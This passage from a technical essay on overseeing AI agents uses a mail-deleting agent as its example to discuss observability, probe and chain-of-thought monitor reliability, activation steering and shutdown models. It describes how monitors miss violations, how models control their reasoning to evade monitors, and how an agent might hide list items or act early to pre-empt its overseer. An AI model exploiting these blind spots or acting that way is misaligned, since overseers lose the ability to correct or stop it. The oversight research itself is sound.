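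Cho and colleagues' method removes most transitions that occur only once, so a rare step may be missing from the model even if it appears in the logs. This simplifies a description of typical behaviour, but the one time the mail agent submitted a job within four seconds may be what the overseer most needs to know. Wang and Wei's standard method instead adds one imaginary occurrence to every transition that experts consider possible, so none of these transitions has a probability of zero, even if it was never observed. The probability given to an unobserved transition is an assumption, but it is safer for oversight than zero. A harness model includes rare steps because it allows every reply, but it doesn't show how rare they are.

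### Signs that a model no longer fits

An overseer can compare an agent's logs with its model while the agent is in use. The simplest check is to replay each run on the model and see which steps the model allows. When Cho and colleagues replayed runs from one collection on a model built from another, the model allowed at most about half of the steps. This check reveals when an agent is doing a different kind of work, but it was no better than chance at identifying runs that would fail, because failing runs mostly consist of steps the model allows.

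A finer check measures how surprising the agent's steps are. A step to which the model assigns probability P has a surprise of −log₂ P, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 6.6 bits for 1/100. If the average surprise rises over several days, the agent's habits have changed, even if every step is still possible under the model. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds statistical tests of whether a Markov chain fits an agent's runs, with intervals that show how uncertain the chain's probabilities are. These help the overseer avoid reacting to ordinary variation.

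| Sign | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains a step the model does not allow | New inputs, an update or rare behaviour | Add the step and repeat the test for full control |
| Average surprise rises | The agent's habits or its inputs have changed | Estimate probabilities and timing again |
| After the same trace, a command works once and fails once | The agent has a hidden state that matters | Add a notice, or a command that works in both states |
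| A run is longer than any test run | The tests do not cover what happens next | Rely only on commands that the harness carries out |
| The version of the model, harness or mail server changes | Earlier results may no longer apply | Repeat the tests before relying on the model |

The first three signs appear only after the agent has done something new, which may be too late if the action is irreversible. The last two can warn the overseer in advance, but only if her screen shows how long the run has lasted and the supplier announces every update.

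## Judging which interventions are available when the agent's state is partly hidden

A model of the agent shows which commands each state accepts, but the overseer has to work out which state the agent is in. She doesn't see the agent's internal actions, so several states may fit what she has seen. In some systems she can still know which interventions are available, but in others she can only estimate how likely each one is to work.

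### Keeping every state that fits the trace

The exact method is to track the set of all states the agent may be in. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) calls this set the current-state estimate. The construction of a full-control model tracks the same sets.

For the mail agent, the set of possible states begins as {idle}. After "start", it becomes {working, submitted}, because the agent may submit its job without the employee seeing it. If the employee then clicks "pause" and the agent accepts it, the job had not been submitted, so the set becomes {paused}.

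Let X(σ) be the set of states that fit the trace σ, and let A(s) be the commands that state s accepts at once. Then:

c is known to be available if c ∈ A(s) for every s in X(σ)

c is merely possible if c ∈ A(s) for some but not all s in X(σ)

| Trace | States that fit | Known to be available | Merely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | idle | start | – |
| ⟨start⟩ | working, submitted | – | pause |
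| ⟨start, pause⟩ | paused | resume | – |
| ⟨start, pause, resume⟩ | working, submitted | – | pause |
| ⟨start, finished⟩ | idle | start | – |

The same calculation works for interventions outside the transition system, such as revoking the agent's token. For these, the overseer asks in which of the states the intervention would pass all four tests of availability.

A program that follows a single run needs only the current set, and Yin notes that each update takes polynomial time. The mail agent's screen could therefore show the result as the agent works, for example by labelling the pause button "may no longer work".

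The result depends on the engineer's model of the agent. If the model includes steps that the real agent never takes, the set of possible states is only larger than necessary. But if the model lacks a step that the agent does take, the set may omit the agent's true state. Sometimes the set then becomes empty, which proves that the model is wrong, but a set that omits the true state can also look plausible.

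The employee can also learn about the agent's state from a refused command. If the harness answers a late click with "pause refused", she can rule out every state except submitted, and she knows that she must try something else. Later evidence can also show what state the agent was in earlier, which Yin calls delayed estimation. For instance, when "pause" succeeds, the employee learns that the agent was still working just before her click. This is useful for reviewing an incident but comes too late for choosing the intervention.

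### When observation is enough

A discrete-event system changes state in jumps, such as when a job goes out. Engineers use three standard properties to judge whether someone who sees only part of what happens in such a system sees enough.

The first, observability, is about choosing the right control. In this theory, a supervisor can prevent only some events, which are called controllable. Suppose the mail agent's harness can hold back a deletion job, and the employee wants to hold back only jobs that include a contract. The screen doesn't show what is on the list, so a run with a contract looks the same to her as a run without one. Whatever she does will be wrong in one of the two cases.

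Feng Lin and Murray Wonham defined observability to exclude this situation. A specification is the set of runs that the supervisor wants to permit. It is observable if, whenever two permitted runs look the same and a controllable event could come next in both, it permits that event after both runs or after neither. The supervisor can then follow a uniform strategy, which prescribes the same choice after runs that look the same.

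According to *Supervisor Localization for Large-Scale Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2017), a supervisor that achieves a specification without blocking the system's task exists if and only if the specification is observable and controllable. A specification is controllable if it never requires the supervisor to prevent an event that nobody can prevent. The employee could make her specification observable by having the screen show the list. She could also hold back every job until someone has read its list, but then the agent would never delete anything by itself.

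In Yin's terms, observability requires the supervisor to tell apart any two states that need different controls. An engineer can list those pairs and have a program run two copies of the system side by side, as in the test for full control. If the copies can reach a listed pair by the same trace, the system fails the test. Full control is the case where the list contains every pair of states that accept different commands.

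A system is diagnosable if an observer can eventually tell that a hidden event, usually a fault, has happened. Meera Sampath and colleagues gave the standard definition in 1995. For every run that ends with the hidden event, there must be a number n such that after any n or more further steps, all runs that fit the observed trace contain the event. To test this, a program compares two copies of the system and looks for a loop in which both keep producing the same trace although the event has happened in only one of them.

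The mail agent is diagnosable if we treat submission as the hidden event. The next step after submission is always "finished", and every run with "finished" in its trace contains a submission. An overseer can therefore detect a submission after one step (n = 1), but that step takes three minutes, and by then the server has deleted the mail. Diagnosability only bounds the delay in steps, so an overseer who relies on it must also check the delay in seconds against her deadline.

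Until "finished" appears, the employee cannot be certain that the server is deleting, because no trace rules out every state except "submitted". This property, called opacity in computer security, is a defect for oversight, but security designers want it because it keeps an eavesdropper from being sure that a system is in a secret state.

The employee would like to know for certain that a submission is coming before it happens. Yin defines this as prognosability, which means the overseer can predict every occurrence of the event without false alarms. The mail agent is not prognosable. It can submit at any moment after "start", but she could also pause it first, so no trace guarantees that a submission will follow.

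Detectability concerns whether an overseer can determine the agent's exact state. Shu, Lin and Ying proposed it in 2007, according to *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021). Masopust (2017) lists four versions in *Complexity of Deciding Detectability in Discrete Event Systems*. Under strong detectability, the overseer always knows the state after some fixed number of observations, in every run. Under strong periodic detectability, she may lose track of the state, but she knows it again at least once in every fixed number of observations. The two weak versions require the same for at least one run. The overseer's own commands count as observations here, because she sees them too.

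The mail agent is not strongly detectable, because every new "start" makes its state uncertain again. It is strongly periodically detectable, because the next "pause" or "finished" always removes the uncertainty. A program can test both strong versions in polynomial time. Testing the weak versions is PSPACE-complete, which makes it impractical for large systems. Masopust shows that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if the system's only loops lead from a state back to itself. This matters little to overseers, because the weak versions guarantee only that the state can be determined in at least one possible run, which is of little use to them.

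| Property | The overseer's question | Original mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Do I see enough to choose the right control? | No, if she wants to hold back only jobs with contracts |
| Diagnosability | Will I find out that the job went out? | Yes, when the server has finished |
| Strong detectability | Will I come to know the exact state for good? | No |
| Strong periodic detectability | Will I keep regaining certainty about the state? | Yes, at each "pause" or "finished" |

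Detectability is a stronger condition than an overseer needs. In the version of the mail agent where "pause" also cancels the job, the employee always knows that "pause" will work, even though she never knows whether the agent has submitted the job.

These tests usually assume that the system never gets stuck and never runs forever without producing anything visible. If the mail server crashes halfway through a job, "finished" never comes, and the employee may never learn that the agent submitted. Zhang (2026) found in *A remark on diagnosability verification* that a test published in 2011 can give the wrong verdict for such systems, although its creators had claimed it needed no assumptions. Their proposed fix is to add an invisible loop to each state where the system is stuck, but this can change whether the system is diagnosable. An engineer can avoid part of the problem by adding a timer,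 which makes "no reply for five minutes" an observation.

Sensors can also fail. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) extends diagnosability to this case by again searching for pairs of runs with the same output, where the output now depends on how the sensors may behave. If a submission notice may fail to appear, a screen without one could mean that the agent is still working or that it has submitted. "Pause" is then only possibly available. This is true whether the notice fails half the time or once in a million runs, so an overseer needs probabilities to take the failure rate into account.

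### How likely "pause" is to work

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of submitting in each second after "start", if it hasn't done so already. A job takes three minutes, so during the first seconds no job can have finished. The chance that the agent is still working after five seconds, and that "pause" is therefore still available, is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

Now add a detector that catches 90% of submissions and raises a false alarm in 5% of the runs without one. It gives one verdict after five seconds and stays silent. If the agent has submitted, the detector had a 10% chance of staying silent. If the agent has not submitted, the chance was 95%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that "pause" is available is

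(0.59 × 0.95) / (0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.10) = 0.93

If the detector catches only 30% of submissions, its silence tells the employee much less:

(0.59 × 0.95) / (0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.70) = 0.66

As time passes, the lack of an alarm becomes less reassuring, even with the better detector. The table assumes that the detector runs only once, at the time shown, and that its error rates are the same whenever it runs.

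| Seconds since "start" | No detector | Silent, catches 30% | Silent, catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The employee also needs time to act. If she takes two seconds to reach the button, the agent may submit first, so the 0.93 falls to 0.93 × 0.9², or about 0.75.

The 10% is estimated from logs and may be wrong for a particular mailbox. If the true rate on a shared mailbox is 20% per second, the chance after five seconds with no alert from the 90% detector is 0.82, not 0.93. The exact method depends only on which steps are possible, while the probabilities also depend on how often the agent takes them, which changes more easily.

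A second detector helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. If two 90% detectors err independently and neither raises an alarm, the probability rises from 0.93 with one detector to 0.99 with both. It stays at 0.93 if the second detector always gives the same result as the first.

### Probes on activations

The job passes through the harness, so one line of code there can log its submission, and the employee doesn't need a statistical detector for that. Statistical detectors are for what the harness cannot log, such as whether the agent is about to submit the job or has misunderstood which folder to clean.

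One kind of detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Engineers train the probe on examples with and without some property, then set a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. Researchers often summarise a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But AUROC doesn't depend on the chosen threshold, so it doesn't give the two rates the calculation above requires.

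*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that monitors combining activations with visible text reached an AUROC of 0.957 at recognising high-stakes inputs and 0.935 at predicting refusals. But with thresholds fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 64% and 72% of cases, respectively. If a detector of submissions caught 64% of them at the same false-alarm rate, the absence of an alarm after five seconds would raise the probability that "pause" is available from 0.59 to 0.79.

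The result for agents was worse. Gao tested whether a probe could predict that an agent would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% threshold the probe caught none of the 38 cases. Other thresholds, meant to give 10% false alarms, gave 18.7% to 20%. Gao calls the test insufficient because the plan required at least 40 positive cases, but the result still clearly shows that a catch rate should not be inferred from an AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had obtained much better results in 2025 with a deception probe on a single model. At a threshold set for 1% false alarms, the probe missed only 4% of deceptive responses on one dataset.

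False alarms also add up when a detector checks repeatedly. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. To set a threshold, an overseer needs harmless cases from separate tasks rather than many steps of the same one. She needs at least 59 such cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

A threshold that was right at first can become wrong when the supplier updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their thresholds fixed across 16 updates of public language models. The thresholds were meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. It fell by half or more in one comparison,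 which makes a probe more permissive than its owner believes. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking AUROC alone would have missed the problem.

A simple repair is to reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts. When Shire and Kim did this, the false-alarm rate returned to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase. But the stored prompts have to be trustworthy. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts chosen to score high, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

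Probes can also fail on new data even when the model stays the same. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) finds that probes usefully complement classifiers that read text, but changes in the data remain difficult for both.

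Small numerical differences between computers matter much less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) ran 768 probes under different hardware settings. When two runs produced the same text, the probe's verdict changed in about 0.12% to 0.15% of cases. When the texts diverged, it changed in 12.9% of cases, but then the probe was reading different inputs.

### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

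Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. The main benefit for an overseer is earlier warning. A monitor that reads only actions may notice the deletion job just as "pause" stops working. If the agent writes that its list is complete and it will now submit, a monitor that reads the reasoning can alert the overseer while the agent is still in the working state.

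In 2025 the evidence was mixed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called monitoring a model's chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Leading models scored high on both. But reasoning can meet both criteria and still omit what influenced the model. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 that gave models hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

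OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. In the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done during tasks, and OpenAI compared the answers with the known truth. Monitors that read Astra's reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions. But Astra scored lower on monitorability than its predecessor for most reasoning lengths, and also when the monitor saw both reasoning and actions. It scored higher when the monitor saw only actions.

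OpenAI attributes most of the decline to reasoning that is shorter, less informative and sometimes empty. Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning. When the chain of thought is empty, the monitor raises no alarm whatever the agent is about to do, so by Bayes' rule the lack of an alarm shouldn't change the overseer's estimate of what the agent will do. In most tests the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained on questions about destructive actions.

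Astra is also better at shaping its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), it complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. These results make the finding in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published six months earlier, out of date. Any detector's measured catch rate may overstate how often it would catch an agent that deliberately tries to evade it.

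The decline may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied what affects two indirect measures, a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control that reasoning. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

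Giving a monitor more to read can make it miss more violations. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. If both versions had a false-alarm rate of 5% and raised no alarm, the chance that "pause" is available after five seconds would be 0.88 with the actions-only version and 0.73 with the version that also saw the reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI gave neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop in detection. A plausible explanation in the reasoning may have misled the monitor, and the Institute warns that models of the same family may share blind spots. Since monitors that read the reasoning did better in OpenAI's own tests, an overseer should measure both versions on her own tasks before choosing one.

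### Better sensors, better commands or an earlier stop

A sensor helps because the employee can act on its reading, by turning to another intervention or stopping the agent sooner. It doesn't make "pause" work more often. With the 90% detector, the chance that "pause" is available after five seconds is 0.93 if the detector is silent and 0.07 if it raises an alarm, but averaged over both outcomes it is still 0.59.

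Suppose she normally decides after five seconds to stop the agent and needs two more to click. The remedies then compare as follows:

| Remedy | Chance that "pause" works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | – |
| Notice when the agent submits | 0.48, but she knows when to try something else | One more signal to watch |
| "Pause" also cancels a submitted job | 1, for messages not yet deleted | Changes to the harness and the mail server |
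| Click at the first doubt, two seconds after "start" | 0.81 | More needless interruptions |

A notice from the harness is the most reliable sensor and takes the least effort to add, provided that every job passes through the harness. Choosing which hidden events to make visible is a standard design problem, which Yin calls sensor selection. The tests for observability and diagnosability can show which notices are enough.

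Statistical detectors cost more. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in its external deployment, at "significant compute cost" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Its internal system can also page people who can stop the work, and keeping them on call adds to the cost. Detectors also need new measurements after every update.

Suppliers may be able to make a model's reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models harder to monitor, and the extra stage improved their monitorability. In other models, it helped both probes and reasoning monitors predict unsafe responses. An overseer cannot do this herself, because it requires retraining the model.

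If a command works in every state, the overseer doesn't need to know which state the agent is in or rely on error rates that may change next month. One drawback is the engineering work required, since each system that the agent hands work to has to support cancellation. A drastic version, such as shutting down the mail server, is easier to build but interrupts everyone else's work.

Stopping early needs no new technology. Let p be the chance that "pause" works when the click lands, q the chance that the agent's list contains something worth keeping, L the loss if the server deletes it, and c the cost of a needless pause. If the agent would otherwise submit the list unchecked, clicking is worthwhile when

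p × q × L > c

If restoring a lost folder takes two hours and a pause takes two minutes, an early click with p = 0.81 is worthwhile once q exceeds about 2%. For the later click, with p = 0.48, q must exceed 3.5%. Waiting to learn more also lowers the chance that "pause" works, by a tenth every second.

Interruptions add up if a detector pauses the agent automatically. With ten independent checks per run and a 5% false alarm rate per check, about 40 of every 100 harmless runs would stop at least once. If each of those runs loses two minutes, the total is 80 minutes of lost work. That may be acceptable when the agent is handling a mailbox full of contracts, but not a folder of newsletters.

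When a deletion cannot be undone, the company should first build a command that works in every state. If the mail server doesn't support cancellation, the two-minute hold in the harness is the next best choice. The employee can then use probes and reasoning monitors to decide when to cancel. An alarm is a good reason to stop early, but she shouldn't treat the lack of an alarm as proof that she can still stop the agent later.

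## Predicting the effect of interventions inside the network

The two-minute hold and the "end" command work because ordinary software carries them out. An engineer who can run the network herself can also intervene by changing its activations while it works. She might try to make the mail agent more careful with contracts this way, without revoking a permission or stopping a run. The network can't block such an edit. But each layer computes a long list of numbers whose meaning nobody designed, so it is hard to predict what changing them will do.

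Some researchers start with an explanation of how the network works and test whether it predicts the results of edits, while others start with an edit that looks useful and measure what it does.

### Intervening first or simplifying first

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a simple explanation is faithful to a network. They treat both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that computes each variable from others. In the network, every neuron is a variable. The simple model has only a few variables, and a translation τ turns a state of the network into a state of the simple model. A second translation, ω, does the same for edits. The simple model is faithful if, for every edit i that ω can translate,

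τ(outcome of the network under edit i) = outcome of the simple model under edit ω(i)

The engineer can edit the network and then simplify the result, or simplify the network first and then edit the simple model. If the simple model is faithful, both methods give the same result. An overseer wants the second method because she can often work through it in her head.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The engineer suspects that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c, and she guesses which neurons hold s. She gives the network (4, 5, 6) and records the activations of those neurons. Then she gives it (1, 2, 3) but replaces their activations with the recorded ones. In the simple model, s is now 9 and c is still 3, so the model predicts 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. Neither input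 adds up to 12, so the network would not give that answer for either one without the edit.

An output of 12 would still be weak evidence for this particular model. Each number in the source is three more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing the sum of any two of them adds six. A less regular source separates the possibilities:

| What the replaced neurons really hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 0, 9) |
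|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 7 |
| b + c | 12 | 10 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that hold:

accuracy = (interchange interventions where network and simple model give the same output) / (interchange interventions tried)

If a, b and c are single digits, there are a million possible pairs of base and source. Suppose the neurons really hold b + c. The engineer's model would then be right for only 6.7% of random pairs, but it would be right for every pair in which a and c change by the same amount from base to source. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the engineer also reports how she chose the pairs.

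A network can give correct answers for the wrong reasons, and testing it with interventions can reveal this. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four possible inputs of a small logical task, but a simple model of the task predicts the effects of interventions on the network with only 81.25% accuracy. The simple model has two intermediate variables, and each can be tested with 16 ordered pairs of inputs. This gives 32 predictions, of which 6 fail.

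Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for which every prediction of a simple model holds. The network receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, and all 531,441 ways of replacing both intermediate results at once give the output the simple model predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls such a perfect match unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks. These networks also tend to spread one piece of information over many neurons. The paper's method therefore rotates the activations into new coordinates, makes the replacement there and rotates them back.

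For the mail agent, the useful variable might be whether a message is worth keeping. If the engineer finds activations that hold this judgement, she can copy them from a message the agent kept to one it is about to delete, and the simple model predicts that the agent will keep that one too. If 98% of such predictions are correct on mailboxes like the employee's, the employee can expect the edit to work about 98% of the time. But the figure covers only values that occurred. Geiger and colleagues interpret a group of activations only if some input produces them, so testing with copied activations gives no assurance about setting "worth keeping" to ten times its highest recorded value.

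### Mappings that fit almost anything

The engineer has to choose how to translate activations into the simple model's variables, and this choice can undermine the test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under some further assumptions, if the translation is unrestricted, any simple model that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every output can be reached from every layer. It also assumes that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the simple model's steps.

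For example, suppose the adding network computes b + c, but its activations still contain enough information to recover all three numbers. A flexible mapping can decode them, compute a + b itself and, after a replacement, write back whatever activations make the network output 12. The accuracy is then perfect, although the network never computes a + b.

The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not do the task. In one, a sentence introduces two people and says that one gave something to the other, and the network has to supply the recipient's name. Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest had learned the task. With a flexible mapping, the simple model still perfectly fitted untrained networks of every size, which contained only random starting values. On a version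 of the task with matching pairs, a small random network reached over 80%.

There are several replies, some from Sutter and colleagues. They describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, which may be impossible to learn from limited data. When they tested a learned mapping on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. A linear mapping, which can only rotate the activations, also followed the network's real ability more closely during training, though it sometimes scored higher than the network.

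Allowing only linear mappings would block the trick, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known exception among the causal variables found in pretrained large language models. But it cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, so a linear search could miss information that a network stores. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a mapping should be and recommend judging case by case.

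The objection is more serious for a scientist, who wants to know whether the network really adds a and b, than for an overseer, who only needs the edit to have the predicted effect on the cases she will meet. The test with new names therefore matters most to the overseer. The engineer should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the simple model fits that copy just as well, the good score came from the mapping, and the engineer has learned little about the agent.

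### Adding a direction

Activation steering needs no explanation of the network. The engineer picks a direction in the space of activations and pushes the network along it:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is the direction of the push and α is its strength. A common way to find w is to take the average activations over examples that show some property and subtract the average over examples that don't.

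*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of controlling a model. It used 500 concepts and two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, each edited at two layers. Most methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The model then answered ordinary instructions while the edit pushed it to bring in the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 edit strengths on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

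| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Recognising the concept (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained both to recognise and to steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder (features found without labelled examples) | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

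Prompting, here with an instruction that a language model wrote for the concept, scored higher than every edit. Its lead was larger on the larger model, where it scored 1.07, compared with 0.71 on the smaller one. The edit that uses the difference between averages scored 0.24 on both. Two models are too few to show a trend, but these results give no reason to expect steering to catch up with prompting as models grow.

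The row for the linear probe shows that its direction was among the best at recognising a concept but among the worst at producing it. So an engineer whose probe reliably detects that the mail agent is about to submit a job cannot assume that pushing the activations in the opposite direction will prevent the submission.

With every steering method, raising the steering strength α made the replies follow the instruction less well. At earlier layers, the concept became more prominent as α rose, then less prominent as α rose further.

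AxBench is limited as evidence about oversight. It reports mean scores, which don't show how often an edit worked. The replies were at most 128 tokens long, and getting a model to mention a bridge is a different task from keeping it from deleting a folder. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that sparse autoencoders did poorly partly because their features had shallow automatic labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the features with supervision, and the method came close to LoRA's performance. Judging by the scores in the table, it would still be well behind prompting.

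Steering has one advantage over prompting for an agent that works for hours. The engineer reapplies the steering edit at every step, so it stays in force even if the harness drops a written instruction when summarising a long record.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

An edit that works on average may fail on a particular input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises 2024 tests by Tan and colleagues on two chat models, Llama 2-7B and Qwen-14B. The effect of steering varied widely between inputs, and on a significant portion of them it was the opposite of the one intended. This was partly because the models favoured particular answers, such as "A" over "B", even though the training examples were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were mostly hard to steer in the other, so switching models may not help.

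The effects were also smaller when Tan and colleagues added instructions that supported or opposed the behaviour. The directions carried over best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. This is a problem for an overseer, who would want to steer an agent towards caution mainly when it is being careless.

Averages can hide such reversals. Suppose an edit makes the mail agent 20 percentage points less likely to delete a contract on 70 mailboxes out of 100, and 20 points more likely on the other 30. The risk falls by 8 points on average, but an employee with one of the 30 mailboxes would be better off without the edit, and she can't tell that from the average.

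Newer methods try to adapt the edit to each input. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) varies the edit's strength with the context and measures, across 11 tasks, how much steering towards one task interferes with the others. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses a method from control engineering that approximates the network with a linear model and calculates the edit at each layer from the current activations. Both methods address the right problem, but the overseer would still need to know for how many inputs in her own tasks the edit has the opposite of its intended effect.

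### Agents that work for many steps

Tests on single replies can be a poor guide to how an edit will affect agents, which take many steps in a row. If an edit has the intended effect on 95% of steps and its failures are independent, it works on every step of a 100-step run only 0.6% of the time. If the failures instead cluster on certain mailboxes, most runs go well and a few go wrong from beginning to end. An engineer cannot tell from single replies whether the failures will be independent or clustered.

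An agent also reads its own earlier output. If steering makes the mail agent write "keep everything from this sender" in its notes, the note remains after the engineer removes the edit. Removing the edit may therefore not restore the agent's earlier behaviour.

An edit that is always on can also disturb steps that needed no correction. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026), which studies steering as a way to keep agents in a team from overstepping their roles, raises this concern and describes an alternative called conditional steering. In this method, a second direction, calculated from differences between harmful and harmless prompts, determines whether the edit applies. The overseer then depends on a detector as well as an edit, and if the detector misses a case, the edit is not applied.

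### What to demand before listing an edit

Before an overseer lists an edit as an available intervention, she needs evidence about the action she wants to change, from the version of the agent she uses. For an edit meant to protect contracts, the employee should ask the engineer for the following:

1. A prediction made before the test, with the strength of the push. "The agent will leave contracts off its list" can turn out false, whereas "the agent will be more careful" hardly can.
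2. Results on mailboxes and kinds of contract that the engineer did not use to find the direction or choose the strength.
3. The number of runs that improved, stayed the same and got worse, as well as the average. If the edit works in 299 independent runs without a failure, she can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1% of runs like those.
4. The same runs with a random direction of equal strength, and again with a plain written instruction. If the instruction does as well, it is the simpler choice.
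5. Ordinary work with the edit switched on, to see whether the agent still deletes newsletters and fills in its tool calls correctly.
6. Complete runs of realistic length, including some in which the engineer removes the edit halfway.
7. New tests after every update of the trained model.

This evidence covers only effect, one of the four tests of availability. The overseer may have no access to the activations if the supplier runs the model, and editing the network cannot recall a job that the mail server has already accepted. Until she has this evidence, she should list an edit alongside "send a message". Both depend on how the trained model responds, so she should rely on them only when a failure would do little harm.

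## When the agent's own choices decide whether an intervention is available

So far, the agent has moved between states without regard to its overseer. A more capable agent may predict what she will do and act on that prediction. It might submit its deletion job early because the employee seems about to click "pause", or leave a contract off the list on her screen so that she has no reason to click. Whether she can intervene then depends on the agent's goals and knowledge as well as its state.

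### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model the situation as a chain, which they call a shutdown problem:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The agent first makes a decision, D₁, which can affect what the human sees and whether stopping remains possible. The human then requests shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't, and the agent decides whether to comply (D₂). S = 0 means that the agent and any helper agents it has started have actually shut down, and U is the value of the outcome to the human. If the mail agent starts a second copy of itself before the employee decides to stop it, starting the copy is part of D₁, and S = 0 requires the copy to stop too.

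Carey and Everitt set three conditions. In the formulas, o is what the human sees when she decides, E is an expected value, and U₀ is the value of the outcome if the agent shuts down.

**Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the agent is certain to shut down:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The "do" means we set H to 0 ourselves, whatever the human would have chosen, so the condition also covers requests she would never make in practice.

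**Vigilance.** The human requests shutdown whenever, given what she sees, the expected outcome is worse than shutdown:

if E(U | o) < E(U₀ | o), then H = 0

**Caution.** Shutting the agent down would not leave the human below a neutral level, which counts as zero:

E(U₀) ≥ 0

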